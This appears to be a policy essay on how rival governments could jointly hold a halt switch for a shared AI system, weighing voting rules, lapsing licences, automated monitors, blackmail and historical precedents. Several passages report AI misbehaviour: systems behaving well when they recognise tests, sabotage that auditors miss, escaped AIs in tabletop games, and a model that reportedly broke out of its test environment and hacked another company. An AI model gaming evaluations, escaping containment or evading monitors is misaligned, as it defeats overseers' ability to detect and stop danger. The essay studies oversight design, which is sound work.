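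Three independent holders who each catch 51 percent of dangers, with 31 percent false halts, would gain little from voting. A two-of-three rule would still catch about 51 percent, with 23 percent false halts. With two such holders, the any-party rule would catch 76 percent with 52 percent false halts, and unanimity would catch 26 percent with 10 percent false halts. If 1 percent of systems were dangerous, even unanimity would be better than never halting only if a missed halt did more than about 37 times as much harm as a false one. With the original figures of 80 and 10 percent, that threshold falls to about 1.5 times, so better detection could matter more than a better voting rule.

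The best AI auditors probably did better than people in the same experiment. Given one sabotaged and one honest piece of work, Claude Fable 5.1 rated the sabotaged one more suspicious about 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the human auditors and 50 percent for guessing. Different auditors also found different problems, which supports giving each holder its own reviewers. If every holder used the same AI auditor, they would gain accuracy but share its blind spots. No human or AI auditor identified the sabotage in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch. This is some sign that different auditors share blind spots too, but two cases are too few to prove much.

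Reviewing research is a different task from deciding whether to halt a system. Inspectors of a shared system might have months instead of 90 minutes, and might see it do something plainly harmful. But the system might be much more capable than the human saboteur, and could behave well whenever it recognised a test. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), such recognition weakens the conclusions people can draw from an audit. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how AI systems may become harder to audit.

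### What the model cannot settle

A clean audit doesn't show how likely the audit was to find a failure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that if an audit adds newly found failures to those already known, its result is only an upper limit on how well aligned the system is. Estimating the true level requires knowing what share of failures the audit detects. If that share falls as systems grow more capable, measured alignment can stay level while true alignment declines. The owners of a shared system might see years of clean audits without knowing whether their chance of catching a danger was 80 percent or 20 percent.

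The states could plant known faults in copies of the system and count how many each holder's inspectors found. These tests would give better figures than guesses and show whether the inspectors tended to miss the same faults. But they would only measure how well inspectors detect faults that people had thought to plant.

The harm from a missed halt may be even harder to estimate. If a missed halt could lead to human extinction, some people would treat the harm as infinite. The any-party rule would then always be better than unanimity, however many false halts it caused. But by the same reasoning, the owners should never run the system, since no rule catches every danger. Treating the harm as infinite therefore can't help owners choose a rule if they have already decided to accept some risk.

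The owners could instead agree on the highest acceptable chance of missing a danger, then choose the rule that stays within that limit with the fewest false halts. With five holders and the original figures, a limit of 1 percent would mean choosing the two-of-five rule, which misses 0.7 percent of dangers and causes false halts in 8 percent of reviews. A limit of 0.1 percent would require the any-party rule, with 41 percent false halts. The owners would no longer have to assign a value to catastrophe, but they would still have to trust the 80 percent figure.

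## Would the holders act in time?

The error rates in the previous section assume that every holder reaches a verdict and votes on it. In practice a holder might block the decision, hesitate, or make up its mind too late.

### Two institutions with vetoes

The UN Security Council has 15 members. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. Between 1946 and the end of 2025, the permanent members cast more than 300 vetoes and the council adopted about 2,800 resolutions.

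Those totals are a poor measure of paralysis. Two members sometimes veto the same draft, so there are fewer blocked drafts than vetoes. But governments often drop a proposal when they expect a veto, and many of the resolutions that passed were routine.

The council is least able to act when a permanent member is the problem. On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 11 members voted for a draft condemning the invasion and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly, which includes every UN member, responded that April by deciding to hold a debate after each veto. The debates embarrass the state that cast the veto but can't overturn the veto, and vetoes have continued. Owners of a shared AI system should expect shame to do little to move a stubborn holder.

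A veto on halting a shared system would differ from a Security Council veto in two ways. States can act without the council's approval, as the coalition that bombed Syria in 2018 did, but an owner without enough keys to halt a shared system might have no other way to stop it. A permanent member also rarely suffers much from the harm its veto allows, whereas a dangerous AI could kill the vetoing owner's citizens. The council's record is therefore most relevant to a system that endangers only some of its owners.

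Every deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania, held the *liberum veto*, which meant that one objection could end a session and cancel everything it had already passed. Władysław Siciński was the first to end a session alone, in 1652, when he refused to let it continue past its time limit.

About 150 sessions of the Polish-Lithuanian Sejm met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed no laws. Failures became more common over time, and under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Some sessions failed because of a formal veto, and others because deputies talked until time ran out.

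Foreign governments, especially Russia and Prussia, paid deputies to block reforms that might have strengthened the country. In 1764 the two powers agreed to keep Poland's constitution as it was, including the veto. Poland abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

Bribery was easier in Poland than it would be among the owners of an AI. If each member of a 200-seat parliament, roughly the size of the Polish chamber, has a 1 percent chance of selling a veto, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With three governments, the chance is 3 percent. But a dangerous AI would have the same motive as Poland's neighbours to win over one holder, and to preserve the rule that lets a single holder block action.

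The Polish veto stopped the work of government, whereas a veto on shutting down an AI system would keep it running. Siciński's refusal to extend the session is closer to an owner's refusal to renew the system's operating licence. Opponents of the unanimity rule and opponents of the any-party rule can therefore both cite Poland.

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose parliament decided by majority vote. The parliament that abolished the veto met in this form. A treaty on a shared AI could likewise suspend vetoes in an emergency, provided no single holder could stop the others from declaring one.

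### Would anyone press the button?

A holder that is free to act may still do nothing. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calls this the most worrying weakness of mutually assured compute destruction, under which the United States and China could each disable the other's new AI data centres.

Nuclear deterrence works by preventing attacks. The United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would fire back. By the same logic, China wouldn't destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's. But the scheme would need China to destroy them if the United States broke the deal and began racing to superintelligence.

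China would have to choose between joining the race and destroying the data centres, which would leave both countries without any. Davidson argues that destruction wouldn't even help China win, because the United States would already be ahead and could copy its model and methods to a safe place first. China would therefore destroy the data centres only if it was convinced that a fast race risked an AI takeover.

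Davidson doubts that such a conviction would last through changes of president and shifts in public opinion. He also points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects companies to push far harder against an order that would destroy most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo answered these objections in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks a government will act if it is frightened enough of losing control of AI or of being conquered by whoever controls it. But he also described a case in which nobody would act. A new president who favours AI takes office after researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies argue that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are only half convinced, but they might be "too chicken" to wreck the economy over something that probably won't happen.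 The United States goes ahead despite their threats, and everyone else hopes for the best.

Kokotajlo accepts that the companies might be wrong, but he still considers this much better than an unrestricted race, because the world would have had several more years to understand AI and criticise the companies' arguments. By assumption, the remaining risk would also be too low for other governments to want to destroy the data centres.

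Davidson's comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out some of what a threat can do before anyone cheats. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating unpunished and lose *L* if its rival pressed the button, which it expects with probability *q*. Cheating pays only if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, which is the same as *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter cheating. Nuclear strategy has also relied on threats that might not be carried out. During the Cold War, the United States was prepared to use nuclear weapons first to defend West Germany, even though the Soviet Union could have struck American cities in return. That commitment was never tested, so no one knows whether a president would have kept it.

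Deterrence is less reassuring for a shared system. Its owners fear a fault in the machine as well as a cheating government, and threatening a halt won't repair a fault, so they would have to carry out the halt. But they might be more willing to order a short pause, because it would spare the factories and robots whose destruction makes Davidson's scheme so costly.

Kokotajlo's defence shows at most that the deal is better than a race, not that the holders would use the switch when they should. The risk that governments tolerate is low only if they have judged it correctly, and he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something very dangerous.

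*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by another of the plan's authors, expresses less confidence that a failed deal would be better than no deal. It accepts that the extra computing could easily make a later race riskier than if there had been no slowdown. It also cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown agreement has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years.

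Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous an unrestricted race would be. Davidson notes that speeding up the race could add little to the danger if it were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, but could add a great deal if the risk were 10 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent without a slowdown and 95 percent under a well-run version of the plan. Someone with those expectations has good reason to accept a switch that might fail.

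Kokotajlo wants halting the system to be costly enough that neither side does it frivolously. But in the same post he argues for putting data centres close to the rival, partly because both countries might not bother to destroy them if doing so were harder. No one has worked out a cost that would prevent careless halts without also discouraging necessary ones.

Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In many of them, leaders let the race continue until an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then suddenly decided to shut everything down. By then it was usually too late. In three or four games, governments closed most of the world's data centres while an escaped AI moved from laptop to laptop to avoid capture.

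About ten games began with the United States and China already wanting something like the plan, and these went better on average. But in roughly two of them, a new American administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AIs took over. Games run by the plan's supporters are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that governments may become afraid later than Kokotajlo's argument requires.

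### How fast a runaway could be

Hesitation is more dangerous when an AI is improving quickly. Davidson calculates that a race after the deal's collapse would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 and 600 times as fast in 2040. If that is right, the holders would have very little time to act.

The calculation starts with the AI Futures Project's forecast that computing power will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 make 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 126-fold growth. Another year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 make 1.9, or about 79-fold. Davidson rounds both to 100-fold.

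The result depends heavily on the fivefold speed-up he assumes for each tenfold increase in computing. In an interview recorded in August 2026 for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing would make research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much would make it ten times as fast. Using those guesses would reduce the 2040 figure from about 600 to about 100.

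| Year the deal collapses | Computing compared with 2030 | Length of race, Davidson's figure | Length of race, Kokotajlo's lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Both columns assume that a race in 2030 would take a year and that enough computing power can shorten every part of the work. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay objects that some experiments take a fixed time. If researchers have to wait a week for a result, more chips won't make it arrive sooner. Suppose such waits take up 5 percent of the original year, or about 18 days. The race would then take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040, even with Davidson's multipliers.

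A runaway might not happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought study, gives a roughly 60 percent chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI took over AI research. But Davidson warns that extra computing could cause a runaway that a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented. He also notes that companies under the plan would publish methods that were too dangerous to use. A cheat could adopt all of them at once, and his multipliers don't account for that.

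Suppose the holders need two days to detect a problem and four to decide, and the chips' licences take another three to expire. Those nine days are about 2 percent of a year-long race, a quarter of a 37-day race and about 60 percent of a 15-day one. On either estimate in the table, the race in 2040 would end before the nine days were up.

Publishing research logs in real time, as Kokotajlo proposes, would speed up detection. He argues that if auditors visited only once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits. But the logs wouldn't make presidents decide faster. Davidson adds that a cheating country could prepare for the delay by secretly disabling the locks on its chips and sending troops to defend its data centres.

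These estimates are for a race between separate projects, but a shared system that began improving itself could develop at a similar speed. Pooling computing would make only a small difference. With the shares in the plan for 2040, the United States and China together would have about 1.6 times as much computing as the United States alone, enough to make progress 25 to 40 percent faster. Other faults could develop slowly. If the system's advice gradually began to favour one owner, for example, a week's deliberation would do little harm.

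The owners could gain time by limiting how much computing power they build. Davidson leans towards starting this way, by banning new chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable alternative, but points out that a country can't uninvent an algorithm the way it can destroy a data centre. He also thinks safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones.

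### No radar for dangerous AI

Speed would matter less if the danger were as obvious as a missile launch on radar. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows the other can see a launch. Governments would trust a warning less if, like warnings about AI, it depended entirely on a panel of experts who often disagree concluding that an attack had begun, or might have.

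Missile warnings can be wrong too. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a warning of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Ground radar would have shown within minutes whether the missiles were real.

If the holders wait before deciding whether to shut down an AI system, they may only get more opinions. In the continual-learning dispute in *AI 2040*, American and Chinese regulators disagree even though they have the same published research. With better monitoring, both governments would know more about what the company was doing, but they could still disagree about whether to stop it.

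### Criteria fixed in advance

The owners could avoid some of this argument by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals with separate AI projects do something similar by telling each other in advance how they would escalate.

The most useful criteria would describe actions that monitors can observe. "The system is training its successor without human approval" is easier to check than "the system has become dangerous", which invites the dispute that the owners want to avoid. In Kokotajlo's example, a rule against AI systems improving themselves would have been triggered as soon as the American companies began the practice, however persuasive their safety argument was.

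The price is that the rule would also halt self-improvement that really was safe. Monitors would make mistakes as well. Suppose a treaty lists five criteria, and in any month there is a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly reporting that the system has met each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false halt in a year is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ = 26 percent.

Suppose inspectors must confirm each report before a shutdown, and they wrongly confirm 10 percent of the false ones. The chance of a mistaken shutdown then falls to about 3 percent. But if they also reject 20 percent of the true reports, those dangers go unanswered. The system also keeps running while they investigate.

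Knowing the criteria for a shutdown can also change how people behave. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if share prices fell by 7 percent. Many investors hurried to sell before the market closed, which made prices fall faster. The rule closed the markets twice in four days, and regulators then suspended it. Owners who expected an automatic halt might likewise rush to move their work to other systems. A capable AI that knew the criteria could avoid meeting them. Kokotajlo also warns that people could disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research.

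### Licences that lapse

Expiring operating licences can turn indecision into a halt, because a government that needs another week to think doesn't sign.

The effect depends on how often holders are undecided. Suppose that when the system is dangerous, each of two holders wants a halt 50 percent of the time, is undecided 40 percent of the time and wants to continue 10 percent of the time. When the system is sound, the figures are 10, 20 and 70 percent. The holders judge independently, and an undecided holder neither asks for a halt nor signs a licence. (The figures are invented, like those in the previous section.)

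| Rule for two holders | Dangers stopped | False halts per review |
|---|---|---|
| Either can halt by asking | 75% | 19% |
| Either can halt by not signing | 99% | 51% |
| Both must ask | 25% | 1% |
| Both must refuse to sign | 81% | 9% |

If both holders must sign to renew the licence, a sound system stops at about half of all reviews, which is too often for a system that runs hospitals. If one signature is enough, the rule stops more dangers than letting either holder halt the system on request, and it causes fewer than half as many false halts. Expiring licences therefore remove one of the main weaknesses of unanimity, which is that an undecided holder blocks a halt.

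They still don't help against a holder that wants the system to run, such as a government that gains from a fault or has taken a bribe, because that holder's signature alone is enough to keep it running.

A government that has renewed a licence 100 times without trouble may also let officials sign automatically. If undecided holders sign by default, a shutdown is no more likely than if holders had to ask for one, and the licence no longer protects against hesitation. Requiring a fresh safety review before each signature would help prevent this, but a late review could then stop a sound system. If two governments must each sign every month and each misses 1 percent of its deadlines, the chance of at least one such halt in a year is 21 percent.

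### Letting an AI carry out the halt

Davidson suggests a more radical remedy. As the stock of computing grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human to approve. A president's hesitation could then no longer prevent a strike, and a rival who knew this would be less likely to cheat.

The proposal conflicts with Trump and Xi's reported shared view that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI. It also depends on reliable AI, and the switch is needed because governments don't have that. If they could be sure that one AI would judge violations correctly and obey its instructions, they could probably build a shared system that needed halting less often.

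The AI in charge of a shared system's shutdown switch would have to be separate from the system it watched, or the same hidden fault could affect both. Kokotajlo's plan includes independently trained AIs that monitor one another, and the owners could do the same. But a rival that built one of these monitors might hide instructions in it, and the shared system might attack the monitors. In July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for an answer key.

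An automatic monitor would also have many chances to be wrong. If it checks the system every hour, it runs 8,760 checks a year. If an average of one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false halt in a year is 58 percent. To average one false halt per decade, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about one in 88,000 checks.

The owners could measure false alarms by running the monitor for a year or two before connecting it to the switch. They would find it much harder to measure how many real dangers it missed, because they would have few, if any, to test it on.

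Limiting what the AI can do would make its mistakes less harmful. The owners could let it order a pause of a few days and require a human vote for anything longer. If a four-day pause cost $100 billion, as in the earlier illustration, one false pause per decade would cost an average of $10 billion a year. Bombing a data centre by mistake, by contrast, could start a war. A pause would also stop a fast runaway while the governments were still arguing, as long as the AI detected it and the locks worked.

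## Does a switch held by one rival invite blackmail or sabotage?

A government may readily threaten to halt a shared AI system for its own ends, even if it is slow to halt the system when it is dangerous. Suppose A and B are rivals with economies of equal size, and either can stop the system they share. A standoff with the system off would cost A 2 percent of a year's output and B 10 percent, because more of B's economy runs on the system. The two are also arguing over a trade rule worth 3 percent of output to whichever side gets its way.

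A can credibly threaten a halt because, if B gives in, A loses 2 percent to gain 3. B has good reason to give in, since it would lose 3 percent by conceding and 10 percent by holding out. B can't credibly make the same threat, because it would lose 10 percent to gain 3.

More generally, let *H* be what the halt costs the side that orders it, *V* the value of the dispute to that side, and *y* the chance that the other side yields. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile if

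*y* × *V* > *H*.

If the other side is sure to yield, A can make threats over anything worth more than 2 percent of its output, and B only over something worth more than 10 percent of its own. In disputes between those figures, only A, which depends less on the system, has leverage. It loses that leverage if B is stubborn enough. In the trade dispute, A needs B to yield at least two times in three, so A's threat is a bluff if B's public is as willing to suffer as to submit.

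If A threatens to shut the system down and B concedes, the system keeps running and no false halt occurs. A could win repeated concessions this way over ten years in which the owners never stopped a sound system.

B has some ways to resist. If it expects four more disputes of this size, it might accept a loss of 10 percent now to win 12 percent later. It can also retaliate outside the system. Just Security notes that China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which AI chips and data centres need, while the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips. If B answered A's halt with a mineral embargo that made A lose another 4 percent, A would lose 6 percent in total to gain 3.

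B could also keep older systems ready as a backup. If that cut its loss in a shutdown from 10 percent to 3 percent, A could no longer demand much. But A could keep a backup too, and if its own loss fell from 2 percent to half a percent, it could credibly threaten a shutdown over much smaller disputes. Neither government could easily tell whether the other was building a backup to resist blackmail or to commit it, and both would have a reason to rely on the shared system less than they had planned.

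### Halting the system to hurt a rival

A blackmailer would rather not carry out its threat, but some governments might want the damage itself. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* has China halt everything for this reason, because it would lose less than America. Suppose a government values each dollar its rival loses at *s* dollars to itself, and the rival loses *R*. The government gains from a halt if

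*s* × *R* > *H*.

If A loses 2 percent and B loses 10 percent, A gains if it cares more than a fifth as much about B's losses as about its own (*s* > 0.2). B gains only if it cares more than five times as much about A's losses as about its own.

Kokotajlo would deter misuse by making the button harmful to whoever presses it. For lesser quarrels, he told 80,000 Hours, governments would fall back on the usual pressures, such as tariffs or leaving a country out of the next Olympics. This works well against blackmail, because A's threat over the trade rule fails once A would lose more than 3 percent from a halt, but it works poorly against a government that wants to weaken its rival. Doubling the harm to both sides would raise A's loss to 4 percent and its rival's to 20 percent, and A would still gain whenever *s* was more than 0.2. To deter that kind of attack, the owners would have to make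 their losses more equal, not just larger.

The United States might have more of a motive than China to press the button, since by Davidson's figures for Forethought, mutual destruction in 2040 would raise the US advantage in computing from about 2:1 to 10:1. Davidson also worries that the plan lets China nearly catch up in computing, and fully in algorithms because companies must publish their research. If the deal collapsed and nobody pressed the button, China would keep these gains. An American president who regretted the deal could use the button to undo China's gains in computing, but China would still have the algorithms and probably the chip technology.

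However, the advantage would be in the small amount of computing that remained. The surviving reserves would only match what each country had before the deal, and by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much computing. For every 100 units that existed in 2030, the United States would fall from about 350,000 units to 80, and China from about 200,000 to 8. A government would want that only if it cared a great deal about its rank.

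The critic and Davidson suspect different countries because the critic considers how much of each economy runs on AI, while Davidson considers how much computing each country would have left. A country could be better off than its rival on one measure and worse off on the other, and how fast it could rebuild would also matter.

The critic's other scenario, an unstable American president who presses the button, doesn't fit either formula. A halt harms the country, but the leader who orders it may be close to leaving office or may not believe the estimates. A government could require a second official outside the president's chain of command to approve a halt, but that would also slow a halt the country needed.

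### A cost that deters misuse but not rightful use

If the cost of a halt is what prevents misuse, it has to fall within a certain range. It must be more than the largest ordinary dispute is worth, or blackmail pays. It must also be less than the damage a holder expects from a dangerous system, or nobody will halt one. With *p* for the probability of danger and *D* for the damage, the condition is

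*V* < *H* < *p* × *D*.

Suppose the largest ordinary dispute between the rivals is worth $1 trillion and a dangerous AI would do $50 trillion in damage. Pressing the button must cost a government more than $1 trillion to deter blackmail, but less than the expected damage so that a worried government would still press it. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the expected damage is $5 trillion, so any cost between $1 trillion and $5 trillion works. At a 1 percent chance, the expected damage is only $500 billion, so no cost meets both conditions. A costly button is therefore least useful when the evidence of danger is still weak.

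Unequal dependence narrows the range further. Suppose again that a halt costs B five times as much as it costs A, and that the chance of danger is 10 percent. To deter A from blackmail, the halt must cost A more than $1 trillion. But then it costs B more than $5 trillion, so B won't halt the system even when it has good reason to fear it. The range is empty unless the ratio of B's cost to A's is smaller than the ratio of the expected damage to the amount at stake in the largest dispute.

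The rivals could deter misuse of the switch by making it cost more than honest use. Suppose a pause costs the holder that orders it $100 billion, and the holder also stakes $2 trillion, deposited in advance with a neutral bank. It forfeits the stake if inspectors decide it had no real evidence of danger, but keeps it if they decide it did, even if the system turns out to be sound. If inspectors reject 90 percent of baseless alarms and 20 percent of honest ones, a blackmailer who orders a pause expects to lose $1.9 trillion, and an honest holder $500 billion. A threat to pause the system over a $1 trillion dispute would no longer be credible, yet a holder with real evidence would still order a pause once the chance of danger passed 1 percent. The scheme depends on inspectors whom both rivals accept, and it would not stop a holder willing to forfeit the money to hurt its rival.

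### Kaesong: two shutdowns and a pledge

The Kaesong Industrial Complex, a factory park in North Korea just across the border from the South, opened in 2004. By 2013 about 120 South Korean companies employed more than 50,000 North Koreans there. The South supplied capital and electricity, and the North supplied land and workers, so either government could close the complex.

North Korea depended on the Kaesong Industrial Complex far more than South Korea did. The complex produced about $470 million of goods in 2012, less than 0.04 percent of the South's output. Its wages brought the North around $90 million a year in foreign currency, which the North had few other ways to earn. That was roughly 0.3 percent of the North's estimated output.

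The North closed the complex first, although the bargaining model would predict that only the South could threaten a closure. In April 2013, during a crisis over its nuclear programme and joint American and South Korean military exercises, the North barred South Koreans from entering and then withdrew its workers. It had complained about South Korean media reports that it would never close the complex because it needed the money. The prospect of a large loss is a weaker deterrent when a government feels it has to prove it isn't afraid of the loss.

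The complex reopened that September, after the two governments agreed in August to keep it running regardless of the political situation. The South had wanted only the North to promise this, but both did in the final text.

The South broke the promise on February 10, 2016, when it suspended operations after a North Korean nuclear test and a rocket launch, claiming that the wages were funding weapons. The North expelled the remaining South Koreans the next day and seized the companies' property. In 2017, a panel appointed by the next South Korean government reported that there had been no firm evidence for the claim about wages.

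The closure didn't win the concession the South wanted either, since North Korea tested another nuclear weapon that September. Kaesong suggests that a pledge not to halt a shared system offers little protection if each owner can still halt it. It also suggests that a government that would lose little from a halt may order one even when it is unlikely to change its rival's behaviour.

### The space station: threats that nobody carried out

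The International Space Station has been in orbit since 1998. Its Russian section has the main thrusters that keep the station from falling, and American solar arrays supply much of the Russian section's power. Any partner can leave with a year's notice.

From 2011 to 2020, the United States also relied on Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. When the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that it send its astronauts up by trampoline. He also said Russia would reject an American request to keep operating the station after 2020. Russia later agreed to stay until 2024.

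The threats resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Rogozin, who now ran the Russian space agency, asked who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In April he said normal cooperation would be possible only if sanctions were lifted. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, said Russia had decided to leave "after 2024". The partners kept their sanctions, and in 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028.

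In the model's terms, Russia's threats weren't credible because, if it had carried them out, it would have lost its only space station and, for years, the fees NASA paid for seats on Soyuz. Russia's own cosmonauts on the station also needed American-supplied electricity. Meanwhile, the United States was becoming less dependent on Russia. SpaceX began flying astronauts in 2020, and an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022.

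The owners of a shared AI system could divide its essential parts between them, as the partners in the International Space Station do. If one country hosted the memory and the other the processors, neither could run the system alone, and a halt would deprive both of most of its benefits. The division would also make it harder for either to restart its own half after a halt. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because no economy depends on the space station. The most that Russia could threaten was an embarrassing and dangerous loss.

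### Snapback: a switch with disputed owners

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran but included a way to restore them, known as snapback. Any other state in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, they returned. Since a permanent member could veto that resolution, the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone.

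The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but in August 2020 it tried to trigger snapback, which would restore UN sanctions on Iran. It argued that it could still do so because the Security Council's resolution listed it as a participant in the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen council members disagreed, and the council's president took no action. In September the United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but hardly any other government enforced them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

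Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the power expired. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed on new inspection arrangements with the UN's nuclear agency in September, but the three governments found this insufficient. Only four council members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27. In response, Iran abandoned the inspection arrangements it had accepted under threat of sanctions.

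Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. In October they declared that the council's resolution had expired, along with the sanctions. The sanctions had formally returned, but Russia and China, two of the council's five permanent members, refused to recognise them.

A cryptographic switch would have worked differently in both disputes. Governments have to enforce sanctions, so in 2020 the other governments could defeat the American attempt by ignoring it. A chip that required an American signature to keep running would have stopped without it, whatever the rest of the council thought. In 2025 the same chip would have stopped despite the Russian and Chinese objections. Putting the halting rule into hardware prevents an objector from ignoring a halt, but it also prevents the owners from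 ignoring a halt that nearly all of them think is improper. At the least, the treaty should specify when a departing state loses its key, and the chips should stop requiring that key on the same day.

### The American "kill switch" of June 2026

A more recent case involved AI. On June 12, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). They were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

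David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

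This was one government acting on one company, and the foreign users had no say. But the halt partly resembled the single licence proposed earlier for a shared system, because the government couldn't cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. The government gave the order anyway, and the disruption was modest because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked.

Foreign politicians concluded that Washington could do the same to them. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said that the United States had a real kill switch over essential technologies and was more than willing to use it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to reply that "There is no government 'magic button.'" The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reported both remarks. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill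 Switch" Fears*, thinks the fear is exaggerated, for much the same reason that Kokotajlo gives: a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them.

Reiners may be right about coercing allies, but the switch gave the government leverage over the company. By October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, was presenting export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A government can first use a power for a stated emergency and later use it routinely to apply pressure.

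The episode also made other countries want to depend less on American AI. Reiners reports that the EU's most senior digital official had asked Washington for a guarantee of future access to chips and models and did not get one. The EU and Canada have been looking for alternatives. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects that it will now be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models. Halting a shared system could have the same effect, even if the halt was ordered in good faith. Each owner would start building a substitute, and the first to finish would be best placed to threaten the next halt.

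### Could rivals just sabotage each other instead?

A formal switch would matter less for blackmail if rivals could already wreck each other's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they can, through methods ranging from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missiles as a last resort. This ability is the basis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it hold:

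1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the component probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) slows AI development by six months or more. On that estimate, sabotage is an unreliable substitute for a shutdown switch.

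Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI improves gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke an attack. Sabotage may also fail, because a project can repair its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Finally, the target can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, as the United States did in 2018 when it declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. In a reply beneath the article, a defender of mutual sabotage says that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a clear enough red line, since the process would probably take months and rivals could detect it.

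The risk of war also makes sabotage a poor tool for blackmail. In the example of A and B, if sabotaging the system carried a 10 percent chance of a war that would cost A half its output, the expected cost of war would be 5 percent of output. That would bring the total cost of sabotage to 7 percent, far more than the 3 percent the trade rule is worth. Refusing to sign a licence costs A only 2 percent, so the formal switch would give A leverage in small disputes that it didn't have before, even though it could always have wrecked the machines.

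For large dangers, an agreed switch is better than relying on sabotage or military threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI projects may become so well defended that covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. A switch that the owners had agreed on could still shut the system down without a missile strike.

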